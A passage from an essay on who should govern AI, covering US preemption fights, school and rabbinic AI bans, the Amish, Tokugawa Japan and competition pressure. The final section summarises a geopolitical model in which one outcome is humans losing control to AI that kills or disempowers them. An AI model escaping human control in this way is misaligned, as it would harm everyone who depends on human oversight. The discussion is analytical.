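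President Trump then acted without Congress by signing Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on 11 December 2025. The order directed the attorney general to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and withhold some federal broadband money from states that had them. It also called for a draft law that would preempt state AI laws, but not most state laws on data centres.

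Alan Butler, who heads the privacy group EPIC, pointed out that a president can't repeal a state law by executive order. But a state may give way before a court has ruled. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 AI law. In May 2026 Colorado replaced it with a milder one, and EPIC complained that the new law dropped important safety and testing requirements (Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026)).

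The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 20 March, proposes that Congress let states keep their zoning laws, their general laws against fraud and harm to children, and control over their own agencies' use of AI. States could not regulate the development of AI, which the framework calls "an inherently interstate phenomenon", or unduly burden people who use AI for something that would be legal without it. A state could therefore refuse a data centre and keep chatbots out of its own offices, but it could not regulate how anyone trained a model.

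In June, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page draft bill that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. In return, large frontier developers would have had to publish safety plans and hire auditors. That was more than the 2025 halt on state AI laws offered, which Obernolte had also supported and which put almost nothing in their place. LawAI, a legal research group, thought Congress should reject the draft as it stood but pass a similar bill with narrower preemption of state law.

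The sponsors narrowed their proposal in the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July, which covers only companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. That is a hundred times the level at which the draft treaty on superintelligence would ban training. The act would have stopped states from adding new duties for developers on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute was among the groups that welcomed it, but wanted to be sure that state laws would stay in force until the federal replacements were ready, according to Capitol Releases.

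On 19 November Trahan announced a larger change. Under her new version, federal law sets a minimum and stricter state laws survive, an approach called floor preemption. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes when *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) described them.

### Experiments or a patchwork?

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah, calls the states "laboratories of democracy". They can try different rules, and Congress can copy the ones that work. Fiefia would leave disasters that cross state lines to the federal government, but he opposed taking power from the states for three years because three years is "a lifetime in AI" (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Defenders of a right to build make the same argument for many small experiments with products. The argument works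 best where results appear quickly. If Illinois's audits find problems that New York's reports miss, other states can learn from that within a few years. A rule meant to prevent a rare catastrophe is harder to test, because a state that has had no catastrophe may only have been lucky.

States can also act while Congress argues. Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, said that state lawmakers had been a "backstop" for two decades while Congress stalled. MacKenzie reports that the group complained that preemption under the June draft would turn today's minimum standard into a maximum.

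Technology companies answer that 50 sets of rules are expensive to follow, especially for small firms. Matt Schruers, who heads their trade group CCIA, gave the example of laws that require a service to check its users' ages while restricting the personal information it would need to do so. Those requirements do conflict, but the three states' frontier laws mostly don't. They add paperwork, but a company can obey all of them at once. For example, a company that reports an incident within New York's 72-hour deadline also meets California's 15-day deadline.

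An economist at the tech trade group CCIA estimated in 2025 that federal preemption of state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster use of AI, and that the estimate rests on CCIA's own assumptions. So about 94% of the saving depends on a forecast that state laws will hold back AI across the economy. Of the 1,134 state AI bills from 2025 counted in the same analysis, 131 became law, so the number of bills exaggerates how many rules companies face.

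The other argument for one national standard is stronger. A company usually trains one model for the whole country. If California requires a change in how that model is trained, people in Texas get the changed model too, although they have no vote in California. One large state can in effect set the rule for everybody, as long as companies would rather comply than leave. This is a serious objection to state laws on training for anyone who thinks groups should choose for themselves.

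Preemption doesn't remove that problem. If a Californian company trains a dangerous model under no rule at all, Texans share the risk, and they didn't vote for that either. State rules on training affect people in other states because training does. That is a good reason for a national rule with real duties, but a poor reason to cancel the state rules and put little in their place.

### What a federal floor would allow

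The proposals differ in what a state could still do:

| | Refuse data centres | Keep AI out of state agencies | Have stricter rules on frontier training | Have looser rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No federal statute (today) | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless a court strikes them down | Yes |
| White House framework | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Yes | Yes | Not on its three subjects | No |
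| FRONTIER Act with a floor | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

A national floor lets a state set stricter rules than the country's but not looser ones, so a state couldn't attract AI companies by exempting them from audits. This favours states that want more caution. The likely defence is that people in other states bear part of the risk from a looser rule. A stricter rule can also harm them by delaying or changing a model they want, but that harm is usually easier to repair.

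It may also be hard to tell which of two laws is stricter. Suppose federal law let a company keep its test results secret so that criminals couldn't learn from them, and a state required the company to publish them. The state law would give the public more information but might make an attack easier. A judge would probably have to decide whether the state law was "more protective".

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the three major proposals on frontier AI before Congress in early December 2026: Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act; Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would require approval before a company releases an advanced model; and a draft called the SAFE AI Act, which would let the government limit how fast a developer's models improve. None would override stronger state laws, although overriding state laws had been Washington's main goal for an AI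 bill a year earlier.

None of the three is law, and that may not change soon. Democrats won both chambers in November and take over in January, but neither majority is large enough to override a presidential veto. At a panel on 1 December, Butler didn't expect the president to sign a bill within a year, Fiefia wasn't confident that Congress could pass a comprehensive one in that time, and Schruers expected only some movement. For now, the state laws stand, and the Justice Department's task force can keep challenging them.

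### Face recognition in Europe

The European Union has settled a similar argument by treating some uses of AI differently from others. Its AI Act generally stops member countries from adding their own restrictions on developing, selling or using AI, unless the Act allows them to. In that respect it is closer to the White House framework than to Trahan's floor, although it puts much heavier duties on developers than anything the White House has proposed.

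One of the exceptions concerns police use of cameras to recognise faces as people walk by in public places. The Act forbids this except for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapped child or preventing a terrorist attack. Even then, the police may do it only if their own country has passed a law permitting it, and that law may be stricter than the Act requires. (Ireland and Denmark have special arrangements on police matters.) A country can keep the practice banned by not passing such a law, and no company or neighbouring government can force it to pass one.

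A country's refusal to allow the cameras matters more than a town's vote against a data centre because it covers the use of the technology. If France permits the cameras and Germany doesn't, police in Berlin can't scan people's faces as they walk to work, while French police can still use the cameras to look for a kidnapped child in Paris. Germany has no similar power to keep out a chatbot that meets the Act's requirements, wherever it was trained.

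## Who may decide for a community?

If Germany bans face-scanning cameras from its streets, the ban covers Germans who want the cameras as well as those who don't. Any choice a group makes about AI will likewise apply to some members who would have chosen differently, so the group needs a good reason to decide for everyone, and its members need some protection from the group.

### The case for choosing together

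In Neal Stephenson's novel *Seveneves* (2015), a handful of people survive the destruction of the Moon, and five thousand years later their descendants use the word "Amistics" for a culture's choices about which technologies to live with. Stephenson named it after the Amish, a Christian group who weigh each new machine against their community's rules before accepting it. His characters think every culture makes such choices, often without noticing.

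Brian Boyd applied the idea to AI in *Why We Need Amistics for AI* (The New Atlantis, 2024). He argues that individuals can't make these choices well alone, because habits depend on other people. Parents can more easily keep a child off smartphones if the child's friends don't have them either. When a community doesn't decide together, whatever sells becomes normal, and people argue about it only afterwards.

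Boyd thinks humanity as a whole is too large to choose well. His main example is an OpenAI-funded experiment by the Meaning Alignment Institute. A chatbot asked 500 people how ChatGPT should answer hard moral questions, such as one from a Christian girl considering an abortion. It turned each person's reasons into a short "value card", and participants then voted on which of two values was wiser in a given situation. Afterwards, 89% agreed that the result fairly represented their own value, even if another value had ranked higher.

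Boyd admires this work but objects that whoever frames the options still has the power. In one test conversation, a parent says her son hates taking Ritalin, a drug for attention disorders, and is bored at school. The chatbot suggests talking to the doctor and asking the boy what a good school day would look like. Boyd might tell a fellow father to take the boy out of that school, and he doubts that OpenAI would risk the bad publicity of letting ChatGPT give that advice. An answer designed to suit everyone tends to leave out options that only some traditions would take seriously.

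Boyd has a similar complaint about Yudkowsky's call to shut AI down. Neither he nor his neighbours can do that, and he thinks the demand distracts them from what they can decide. This part of his argument is weaker, because a congregation can discourage its teenagers from treating a chatbot as a friend, but it can't protect them from a disease that somebody else designs with AI. Boyd himself wants a complete ban on weapons that choose and kill human targets on their own, and only governments could enforce one.

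The principle of subsidiarity holds that a decision belongs at the lowest level able to make it well, and that higher levels should take only what lower ones can't or won't handle. Catholic social teaching and the European Union both use it. Under this principle, a school could decide about chatbots in its classrooms while governments dealt with weapons.

Subsidiarity doesn't guarantee that the people at the lowest level agree. Boyd's argument works best for groups that share an idea of a good life. He doubts that even the head of a public school district, who has so many people to satisfy, can have a coherent view of what education is for.

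### Two kinds of democracy

Masley imagines a town where a Catholic majority could vote down a mosque. The example shows what can go wrong when a group decides as one without a shared idea of the good life. He favors "pluralist" democracy, in which people with very different beliefs all get some control over the government but none can use it to impose their way of life. In the "homogenizing" kind, people assume that the good majority already knows how to live, treat anyone who disagrees as illegitimate, and use the vote to make them conform.

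Suppose a quarter of people like a product, half hate it and the rest don't care. A homogenizing democracy would ban it, and Masley thinks the ban would be obviously wrong. But he accepts majority control of grave dangers. He thinks voters may decide whether their neighbours can own nuclear weapons, and he would let them demand unusual measures against AI that threatened everyone.

A vote against a data centre differs from the mosque vote because the town's Muslims need a mosque they can get to, while people who use chatbots don't need a data centre nearby. A refusal costs the landowner a sale and the town some tax revenue, but nobody has to give up a way of life. If most towns refused, however, AI could become scarce or expensive everywhere, and almost none of the people who use it would have had a vote.

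The voters' reasons also matter. One test is whether they would accept the same building, with the same noise and power use, if it stored hospital records. If they would, they are objecting to what other people do with AI, much as the Catholics object to what happens in a mosque. In practice a single majority will contain some voters who would accept that building and some who wouldn't, and a ballot doesn't record their reasons.

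A ban on AI use is easier to judge. A town that forbade residents to use chatbots at home would be a clear case of homogenizing democracy. A blind man who relies on a model to read his letters would lose a lot, while his neighbours would gain very little. A town council that only keeps chatbots out of its own offices interferes much less with how people live.

But leaving everything to individuals and the market can also make people more alike. Google put AI answers at the top of its search results without any town voting on it. Mushkani, Berard and colleagues (2025) warn in *Position: The Right to AI* that AI controlled by a few companies may make cultures more uniform and narrow the range of opinions people hear. They argue that communities should have a right to help set the goals and limits of the systems that shape their lives. A small group that wants to stay different may need power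 over its own schools and institutions, so pluralists have a reason to support some collective choice.

### Who gets a vote?

Before a group can vote, somebody has to decide who belongs to it. Political theorists call this the boundary problem. One example in *Democracy for the 21th century* (2015) is Stockholm's referendum on charging drivers to enter the city. City residents voted in favour in 2006, but commuters from nearby towns would also have to pay, and most voters in separate polls there were against. Holding a vote on who belongs wouldn't help, because somebody would first have to decide who could take part in it. *Future People, the All Affected Principle* quotes the theorist Frederick Whelan, who concluded that democratic theory can't solve the problem.

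The best-known answer is the all-affected principle, which gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision significantly affects. Robert Goodin, in *Proximity Principle, Adieu* (2024), uses it to explain why neighbours usually belong to the same electorate. Neighbours tend to deal with each other often, in depth, on many matters and with near certainty. He thinks these dealings are what matter morally, and that distance is only a rough guide to them, which often fails now that people can strongly affect others on the far side of the world.

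The all-affected principle is circular, because who is affected depends on what the voters decide. If a town refuses a data centre and the developer builds it in another town, the residents there live with the noise instead. Lagerspetz (2015), in *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle*, recounts Goodin's 2007 solution, which was to count everyone who might be affected by any option that could come up. Goodin concluded that in principle we should give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything", but admitted that this wasn't practical.

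Lagerspetz objects that a principle meant to draw boundaries has then abolished them. He also worries about giving votes to people with nothing at stake, as when a decision affects 1,000 people and a million others vote too. Goodin replied that the million would vote at random, so their votes would cancel out.

Random votes by outsiders wouldn't cancel out exactly. If a million outsiders vote by tossing a coin, the gap between the two sides is typically about 1,000 votes, which is the size of the whole affected group. Even if all 1,000 members agreed, they would win only about 84% of the time, and if they split 600 to 400, the larger side would win 58% of the time. Lagerspetz makes a more serious objection, that outsiders often vote from prejudice or a wish to control how others live, and such votes don't cancel out at all. A religious minority that wants to keep chatbots out of its schools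 therefore has good reason to want outsiders excluded from the decision.

Goodin's 2024 proposal is more modest. It keeps some matters private, leaves local ones to local voters and adds a higher level of government for effects that cross borders. Applied to AI, it would look roughly like this:

| Decision | Who is strongly affected | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Asking a chatbot for advice | Mostly the person asking | That person |
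| Allowing chatbots in class | Pupils, parents and teachers | The school or district |
| Hosting a data centre | Neighbours, and everyone on the same grid | The town on noise, a larger region on power |
| Training a frontier model that could cause a global disaster | Everyone | Everyone, through a higher level of government |

For such a frontier model, the narrow and broad versions of the principle lead to the same conclusion. Both the danger and the benefits could reach any country, so no existing electorate, and certainly not the company's board, includes everyone with a strong interest in the decision.

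It is less clear that each person should have an equal vote. Goodin defends equal votes in a parliament because it decides many matters, so a voter with little at stake in one will have more at stake in another. He doubts that this argument works for a body with a single purpose, such as a water board, and a world assembly on AI would also have a single purpose. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, consider whether people who are more affected should get more voting power. Everyone's life would be at stake in a catastrophe, which favours equal votes on that risk. On jobs, a translator may have far more at stake than a plumber. But somebody would have to measure those stakes, and voters would have good reason to exaggerate them.

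Being affected by a decision doesn't always give a person a right to a say in it. In *Who Should Decide?* (2024), Laura Valentini recalls Nozick's example of a woman choosing a husband. The men she turns down may be deeply affected, but they have no right to a say. Defenders of the principle that everyone affected should have a say answer that it applies only within the limits of people's rights. Valentini replies that the principle still can't explain why a university may let a small committee, rather than the whole department, choose a new lecturer. She thinks who should decide depends on the purpose of the activity and on which arrangement serves that purpose best in the circumstances.

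Her argument weakens the case for a world election on frontier AI, since a treaty with good inspectors might protect people better. But it doesn't help companies that want to decide alone. Unlike choosing a husband, creating a risk of death for strangers is not a private right, so the rejected suitors are a poor model for the people AI endangers.

### Rabbinic rulings against AI

Some of the clearest collective decisions against AI use come from Haredim, or strictly Orthodox Jews. In 2023 the rabbinical court of New Square, a village in New York State, banned the use of AI "in all cases", according to Shtetl's *Skver bans artificial intelligence*. In January 2026 the elders of four Hasidic dynasties and more than a dozen religious academies met in Lakewood, New Jersey, and planned a communal fast against AI.

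In *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?*, Keene explains the rabbis' reasons. They value the labour of studying the Torah, the Jewish scriptures, as well as the understanding it produces. In their view, someone who gets a commentary for the Sabbath meal at the push of a button has skipped part of what makes study holy. They also fear that people who get used to an agreeable chatbot will find it harder to live with a spouse who isn't always so. Even an outsider who doesn't share these reasons can see that a community could care about them a great deal.

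The rulings differ in strictness. In February 2026 the Gur dynasty forbade any conversation with AI, even for work, but allowed supervised use of some tools that only produce an output, such as a picture (Israel National News' *Gur Hasidim prohibit use of artificial intelligence*). Another committee varies its rules by age and bars teenagers from using AI on their own, even when their parents are in the room (Israel National News' *Artificial Intelligence*). *The Jewish Case Against AI* (Byron, 2026) notes that traditionalist Orthodox Judaism has no central governing body, and that other Haredi groups mocked the Lakewood meeting and argued that AI has kosher uses.

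These rabbis are unelected. Their authority depends on followers who accept it, and chatbots compete with them directly. In *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend* (Spiriton, 2026), Rabbi Binyamin Chuta, who rules on Jewish law in Israel, says that people who ask AI about the law get a list of opinions and pick the easiest. A ban therefore protects both a way of life and the position of the people who impose it, which is a reason to look closely at how they treat members who disagree.

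### Is it enough that people can leave?

The political philosopher Chandran Kukathas thinks the freedom to leave is the main protection members need. In *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003), he pictures a free society as many separate communities that tolerate each other, like islands in one sea. In his view, a community has no special rights as a group. Its authority comes from members who go along with it, and the state shouldn't reform it, however strict it is, as long as nobody stops members from leaving. He accepts that members may lose a great deal by leaving but denies that this makes them unfree to go.

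This view is attractive mainly because it gives the state no power to decide which ways of life are good enough. A national majority that could overrule the Gur rabbis on chatbots might also overrule them on schooling, marriage or prayer. Masley's worry about towns applies to national governments too, and it is harder to leave a country than a town.

The political theorist Susan Moller Okin replied in 2002 that the people with the most reason to leave are often the least able to. Girls in some traditional communities get less schooling than boys and marry young, so they have little money and few contacts outside. Shared property can make leaving even harder. In 1970 the Supreme Court of Canada denied a share of a Hutterite colony's assets to members who had been expelled after joining another church, although they had worked for years in the colony, a Christian farming community.

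A ban on AI can make it harder to leave a community. Malki, a 21-year-old from Ramat Gan in Israel, told Spiriton that she had grown up believing everything outside her Hasidic community was monstrous, and that she was too frightened to contact the organisations that help people leave. When her parents tried to marry her off quickly, she began asking a chatbot about daily life, work, and how to tell them she was leaving. She can't imagine having left without the chatbot.

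The rabbis could fairly answer that a foreign company's product was persuading their children to leave. Spiriton's test of a heavily filtered computer gives them some support. Its reporter questioned a chatbot while posing as a religious student who felt he should join the army, against his rabbis' advice. The chatbot encouraged him to enlist and told him whom to contact.

Kukathas's standard seems too weak here. If a community's authority is legitimate because members can leave, they need to know what life outside could offer them. A congregation may ask adults not to use chatbots, and may expel those who do. It goes much further when it cuts members off from all outside advice or turns them against each other. In May 2026 the leader of the Satmar dynasty told followers to report anyone they knew of with a connection to AI to their institution at once (Israel National News' *Satmar Rebbe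 warns*). Someone like Malki would then have to hide her questions from her friends as well as her parents. Outsiders can help without overriding the ban by making sure people who leave can find housing, education and someone to talk to.

### Children and the school bans

Children can't leave, so Kukathas's protection does nothing for them until they grow up. The philosopher Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that a child has a "right to an open future", meaning that adults shouldn't close off choices the child will want to make later. In 1972 the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after eighth grade. Justice William Douglas partly dissented, because the court hadn't asked most of the children what they wanted. A few years without chatbots closes off much less than a few years without school, as long as a young person can learn to use chatbots later.

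In September 2026 the two largest American school districts both restricted AI. *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (NYC Mayor's Office, 2026) sets out New York's policy, a one-year pause on generative AI that affects nearly 600,000 pupils up to eighth grade. The policy makes exceptions for pupils with disabilities, pupils learning English and career courses such as computer science. Up to 50,000 high school pupils can take part in five supervised trials, and teachers may still use AI to plan lessons. A panel that includes students and parents will recommend what to do next.

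In Los Angeles, senior school district administrators halted AI use by all pupils on the district's devices. They acted on their own authority after the elected school board had voted to limit screen time, and board members found out at a committee meeting. One member, Nick Melvoin, didn't object to the halt but was uncomfortable that it "didn't really come from the board", according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAUSD adopts moratorium on student AI use* (2026). Parents who had campaigned for a halt were delighted, but a few officials had made the choice for the whole district before anyone who disagreed could argue against it.

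Florida lets each family decide whether its children use AI at school. Under rules from September 2026, schools must tell parents which AI tool they plan to use and how, and offer an alternative without AI (Education Week, *Banning AI Alone Won't Snuff Out the 'TechLash,' Parent Advocates Say*, 2026). This protects dissenting families better than a district-wide rule, but only a common rule can give parents a school where all the pupils write their own essays.

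Some pupils want a common rule too. In Long Beach, California, a member of a student campaign for a ban said most of her advanced history class had used chatbots to meet deadlines. She got an A in the class and then failed the national exam (Long Beach Post's *Students say AI use is rampant in the classroom*). In New York, a high school student presented a petition with more than 1,000 signatures against AI in schools, while others asked the city to extend the halt to high schools. Officials refused to cancel the high school AI trials, but a source at the education department said parents could ask for other assignments (World Journal's *紐約師生反高中AI試點 籲擴大校園禁令*).

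Critics think the bans will backfire. Weber argues in *Panic Drove NYC and LA To Ban School AI — and That’s a Big Mistake* that pupils who never learn to use AI at school will end up letting it do their thinking. If she is right, the districts can change course quickly. According to Mills Rodrigo (2026) in *America’s Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, both blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23 and were moving towards looser rules by the following August. New York's time limit and exceptions suit a city whose parents disagree about what school is for. Los Angeles's halt lasts "until further notice", which makes a vote by the elected board more necessary.

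### Indigenous peoples and consent

The United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples (2007) goes beyond a right to vote. Before a state approves a project that affects Indigenous lands, it must consult the people concerned to obtain their "free and informed consent". Piqua's vote would fail this requirement because it came a year after the city had approved Meta's data centre. Any deal made under a non-disclosure agreement would also fail it.

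Governments and Indigenous peoples disagree about whether this amounts to a veto. The Declaration isn't a binding treaty, and many governments read it as a duty to seek consent in good faith, which lets them go ahead even if consent is refused. Mushkani and colleagues describe a similar gap in AI governance using a "ladder" of participation that the planner Sherry Arnstein drew in 1969. Citizens have control at the top of the ladder, and consultation is on the middle rungs because officials listen but still make the decision.

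Indigenous peoples have a stronger claim to decide for themselves than an ordinary town does. Many governed themselves before the surrounding state existed, so their boundaries are more than lines the state drew for its own convenience. The state also often took their land without asking. But members of an Indigenous people can disagree about who speaks for them. When a company planned the Coastal GasLink pipeline in western Canada, elected Wet'suwet'en councils signed agreements with it, while hereditary chiefs opposed the pipeline. A company looking for a data centre site could face the same split, and it would be tempted to deal only with the leaders who said yes.

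The Declaration also recognises a right to control cultural heritage and traditional knowledge, which matters for training data. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, built its own speech recognition from recordings that Māori speakers had donated, and it has refused to give them to outside technology companies. So it builds its own AI while abstaining from other people's AI projects. Boyd and Masley would both like communities with different values to develop their own models. This is easy to accept for a speech recogniser, but if every community built its own frontier model, many more groups could make a dangerous mistake.

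### Does a company have the same claim?

A company can also make a collective choice about AI. Its claim to decide for its employees looks strong by Kukathas's standard, since an employee who quits may lose wages but seldom loses family, faith and home together. A publisher that refuses AI-written books has as good a right to abstain as a congregation does. American law also sometimes treats companies as having convictions. In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the Supreme Court let family-owned companies refuse, on religious grounds, to provide insurance that covered certain contraceptives. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg objected that the cost would fall on thousands of employees who didn't share the owners' beliefs.

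Boyd's case for communities fits most companies badly. Their owners share an investment more than an idea of how to live, and their employees rarely vote on policy. The employees of frontier AI companies who signed the July letter about the pace of AI could also have resigned, but they couldn't outvote their employers. A company should still usually decide how to do its own work, because it knows the work best and customers can go elsewhere. Those reasons no longer suffice when its work endangers people who are neither employees nor customers. A monastery may refuse AI without asking anyone outside, but its shared faith would give it no more right than OpenAI has to put strangers at risk by training a dangerous frontier model.

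## Can those who abstain hold out?

Competition may make refusing AI unaffordable, even for a group that has every right to refuse. For example, a monastery that lives by selling beer could lose income if rival breweries use AI to cut their prices. The monks might then have to look for donors, live on less or start using AI themselves.

### How competition removes a choice

Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, worked on this problem as a doctoral student. From the 1960s to the 1980s, some scholars wrote about technology as a force that drags people along. A later generation studied inventors and engineers closely and found that people made choices at every step. Dafoe thinks the two groups were looking at different scales. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he recalled the old argument that technology merely opens a door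 and forces nobody to walk through. He replied that "military–economic competition" forces people to walk through it.

When one group adopts a technology that makes it richer or stronger, others may ignore the technology, perhaps for generations. Sooner or later the first group wants something the others have, and it can outbid, undersell or defeat them. They then either adopt the technology too or lose land, customers and members to the group that did. Most groups adopt it well before that point because they can see the threat coming. Dafoe compares them to aircraft designers, who test a wing in a wind tunnel to avoid crashing a plane. This is why the threat of war can shape a country that rarely fights. Milner and Solstad similarly argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that competition between states makes leaders more willing to speed up the adoption of technology,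 because they fear attack or coercion.

A group can fall behind its neighbours without getting poorer. Two regions might start equally rich, with one abstaining from AI and growing by 2% a year while the other uses it and grows by 10%. After ten years, the abstaining region is 22% richer than it was, but the other is more than twice as rich as the abstainers. That may not matter much if the abstainers want goods like bread and shoes. But if both regions want the same farmland, the abstainers will probably lose it.

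So the argument needs several things to be true:

- The technology brings a large advantage in wealth or force, and abstainers can't get the same advantage in another way.
- Adopters and abstainers compete for something, such as land, customers or territory.
- The adopters are willing to use their advantage, and nobody stronger stops them.
- The advantage lasts long enough to wear the abstainers down.

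Dafoe accepts that military competition has declined a lot in modern times, but he thinks the fear of falling behind a rival still influences governments.

### The Amish

The Amish have lived beside richer and better-armed neighbours in America for about 300 years, and their numbers are rising fast. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that 421,200 of them lived in North America in June 2026, 32% more than in 2017. In the previous year they founded 43 settlements and abandoned none.

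The Amish accept some technologies and reject others. Nolt's *You hold the whole world in your hand* describes an Amish inventor who holds patents and runs a workshop full of modern machines but won't have a cell phone. Each church district, a congregation of roughly 20 to 40 households, decides which devices to allow. Twice a year, before communion, its members review the Ordnung, the church's mostly unwritten rules. Baptised men and women have equal votes. A bishop can delay a change or overlook members' experiments, but he can't decide for the district.

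Members care more about whether a device will make people independent of each other than about whether it saves work, so many districts treat owning a thing differently from using it. A man who is not allowed to own a car can hire a neighbour to drive him, because he still has to ask somebody. Rules are strictest in schools, where most classrooms have only a clock, a stove and a hand pump for water. They are somewhat looser at home and looser still on distant building sites.

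Telephones show how long such a decision can take. Amish families in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, had phones at home in the early 1900s, but gave them up together in 1910 after gossip on the lines caused quarrels. Families later shared phone booths at the ends of their lanes. In the 1990s builders began carrying cell phones to sites that had no landline, and many districts might have accepted them if the phones hadn't acquired cameras and the internet. In some districts in Illinois, Indiana and Pennsylvania, members exchanged their cell phones for a wireless box that works with an ordinary handset but can't send texts or go online.

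Prospect's *The Amish approach to AI* (2024) recommends that academics adopt this habit of judging a technology before using it. Its writer tried a Google tool that summarised research well enough to earn a graduate student a good grade, and he feared that scholars who relied on it would lose the ability to do this themselves. But as Boyd argued about smartphones, it is hard to abstain alone, and a scholar who gave up the tool would still compete with colleagues who used it.

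Even so, the Amish feel the pressure that Dafoe describes. Nolt reports that more of their businesspeople called phones essential during and after the 2009 recession, when they had to compete harder for customers. Rising land prices also put pressure on them, and they start new settlements partly to find affordable farmland.

The Amish grow almost entirely through births. According to Penn State, an Amish woman has 6.1 children on average and about 85% of people born Amish stay, while researchers found only 154 converts in 70 or 80 years. If 85% of 6.1 children stay, each woman adds about 5.2 members to the next generation, roughly 2.6 times what it takes to replace her and her husband. With the American average of 1.5 children and the same retention rate, each generation would be about a third smaller than the last. A community that abstained from AI but had ordinary-sized families would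 have to win converts to avoid shrinking, and the Amish example doesn't show that it could.

The Amish also depend on the country around them. They are pacifists protected by its army, and they use public roads, courts and, in some circumstances, outside hospitals. The state also exempts them from several duties. *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court ruling that let their children leave school after eighth grade, shows how such an exemption comes about and how narrow it can be. Three fathers had each paid a $5 fine for keeping a child out of high school. Before the trial, their lawyer proposed that the children spend three hours a week at an Amish vocational school, a compromise already in use in Pennsylvania, but Wisconsin refused. The Court sided with the fathers partly because the Amish had a record of nearly three centuries, obeyed the law and didn't ask for welfare. It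 noted that Congress had already exempted such groups from Social Security taxes if they had existed since 1950, looked after their own dependants and gave up the benefits.

A new community of people who dislike AI would meet few of those conditions. The Court said that if the Amish had rejected modern values for personal and philosophical reasons, as Henry David Thoreau did at Walden Pond, the Constitution's protection of religion wouldn't have covered them. Religious objectors may do better. In *Mahmoud v. Taylor* (2025), the Court relied on *Yoder* when it sided with parents who wanted to opt their children out of lessons using certain storybooks. Parents with a religious objection to classroom chatbots could try the same argument.

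The Amish therefore show that a minority can refuse a technology for centuries if the majority is strong, tolerant and not much interested in what the minority has. We can't infer from their example what would happen to a people without such a majority.

### Japan and the gun

Dafoe's example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, military rulers who governed from 1603 until the 1860s. As he tells it, they brought the country's gunsmiths together and paid them not to make guns, until Japan had forgotten how. The best-known version is *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) by Noel Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College. Perrin argued that the Japanese fought with large numbers of guns in the sixteenth century but gave them up almost entirely for more than 200 years after 1637. Writers who follow him usually explain that guns let a peasant kill a trained samurai, so the ruling class had good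 reason to prefer swords.

The story that Japan gave up guns is mostly wrong, so it offers little encouragement to anyone who wants to give up a dangerous technology. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, explains that Japanese historians reject it because the archives record so many guns. In the Matsumoto domain in 1687, villagers had more than 1,000 guns and the warriors had 200. In the villages of Shiiba mountain, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745, and the villages had 586 by 1836. The 1588 order to confiscate villagers' weapons mainly concerned who could carry swords, a mark of rank.

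Howell (2009), in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan*, argues that villagers treated guns as farm tools, using them to frighten or kill the animals that ate their crops. They began to see guns plainly as weapons again only in the 1840s, as they grew afraid of disorder.

The shoguns did control gun-making tightly, and production fell a long way. The gunsmiths of Sakai, one of the main centres, made 3,883 guns in 1653 but no more than about 500 a year around 1700. The most likely reason is that Japan had hardly any wars after 1638, so nobody needed many new weapons or had much reason to improve the old ones. Japan cut back on guns during two centuries in which it faced no armed enemy. This fits Dafoe's theory better than Perrin's version does, because the theory predicts little pressure where there is little competition.

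The peace ended in 1853, when Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with steamships and demanded that Japan open itself to trade. He demonstrated his cannon and said he would come back with more ships, and in 1854 Japan signed a treaty. After about 15 years of upheaval, a new government set out to learn everything it could from the West. By 1905 Japan had defeated Russia in a war.

Dafoe concludes that Japan's freedom to go its own way lasted only as long as stronger countries left it alone. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him, added that Japan was left alone for as long as it was because it was an island. A people on the open plains of Asia would have felt the threat of invasion much sooner. An ocean protects a country less against AI, which can reach it through a cable. Europe and America also took two centuries to pull ahead of Japan, while an AI developer might open a similar gap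 in a few years.

### What can a middle power do?

AI Scenarios' *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) describes something like Perry's visit on a world scale. It assumes that countries fail to agree on any way to prevent dangerous AI, and it concentrates on the case where AI takes over most AI research. From then on, the country with the best AI researchers, which would themselves be AI systems, improves fastest at everything else too, and its lead keeps growing. Eventually it could overpower every other country. The race then ends in one of three ways:

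- One superpower dominates the world for good.
- A superpower that is about to lose attacks first, and a major war follows.
- People lose control of the AI, which kills or permanently disempowers them.

In the model, middle powers can't stop a superpower's AI programme. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay one by refusing to supply it, but the superpowers could probably build their own supply chains within a handful of years. A few middle powers have nuclear weapons and might threaten to use them. That threat wouldn't be very believable, because it is so extreme and because AI improves gradually, which makes it hard to say exactly which step should set off a nuclear war.

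The remaining option is the "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power allies itself with one superpower. This works only if the patron wins the race, keeps control of its AI, avoids a major war and then respects its ally's independence, although nobody could force it to. Suppose each of these has a 70% chance, given that the earlier ones have happened. The chance of all four is then 0.7⁴, or about 24%.

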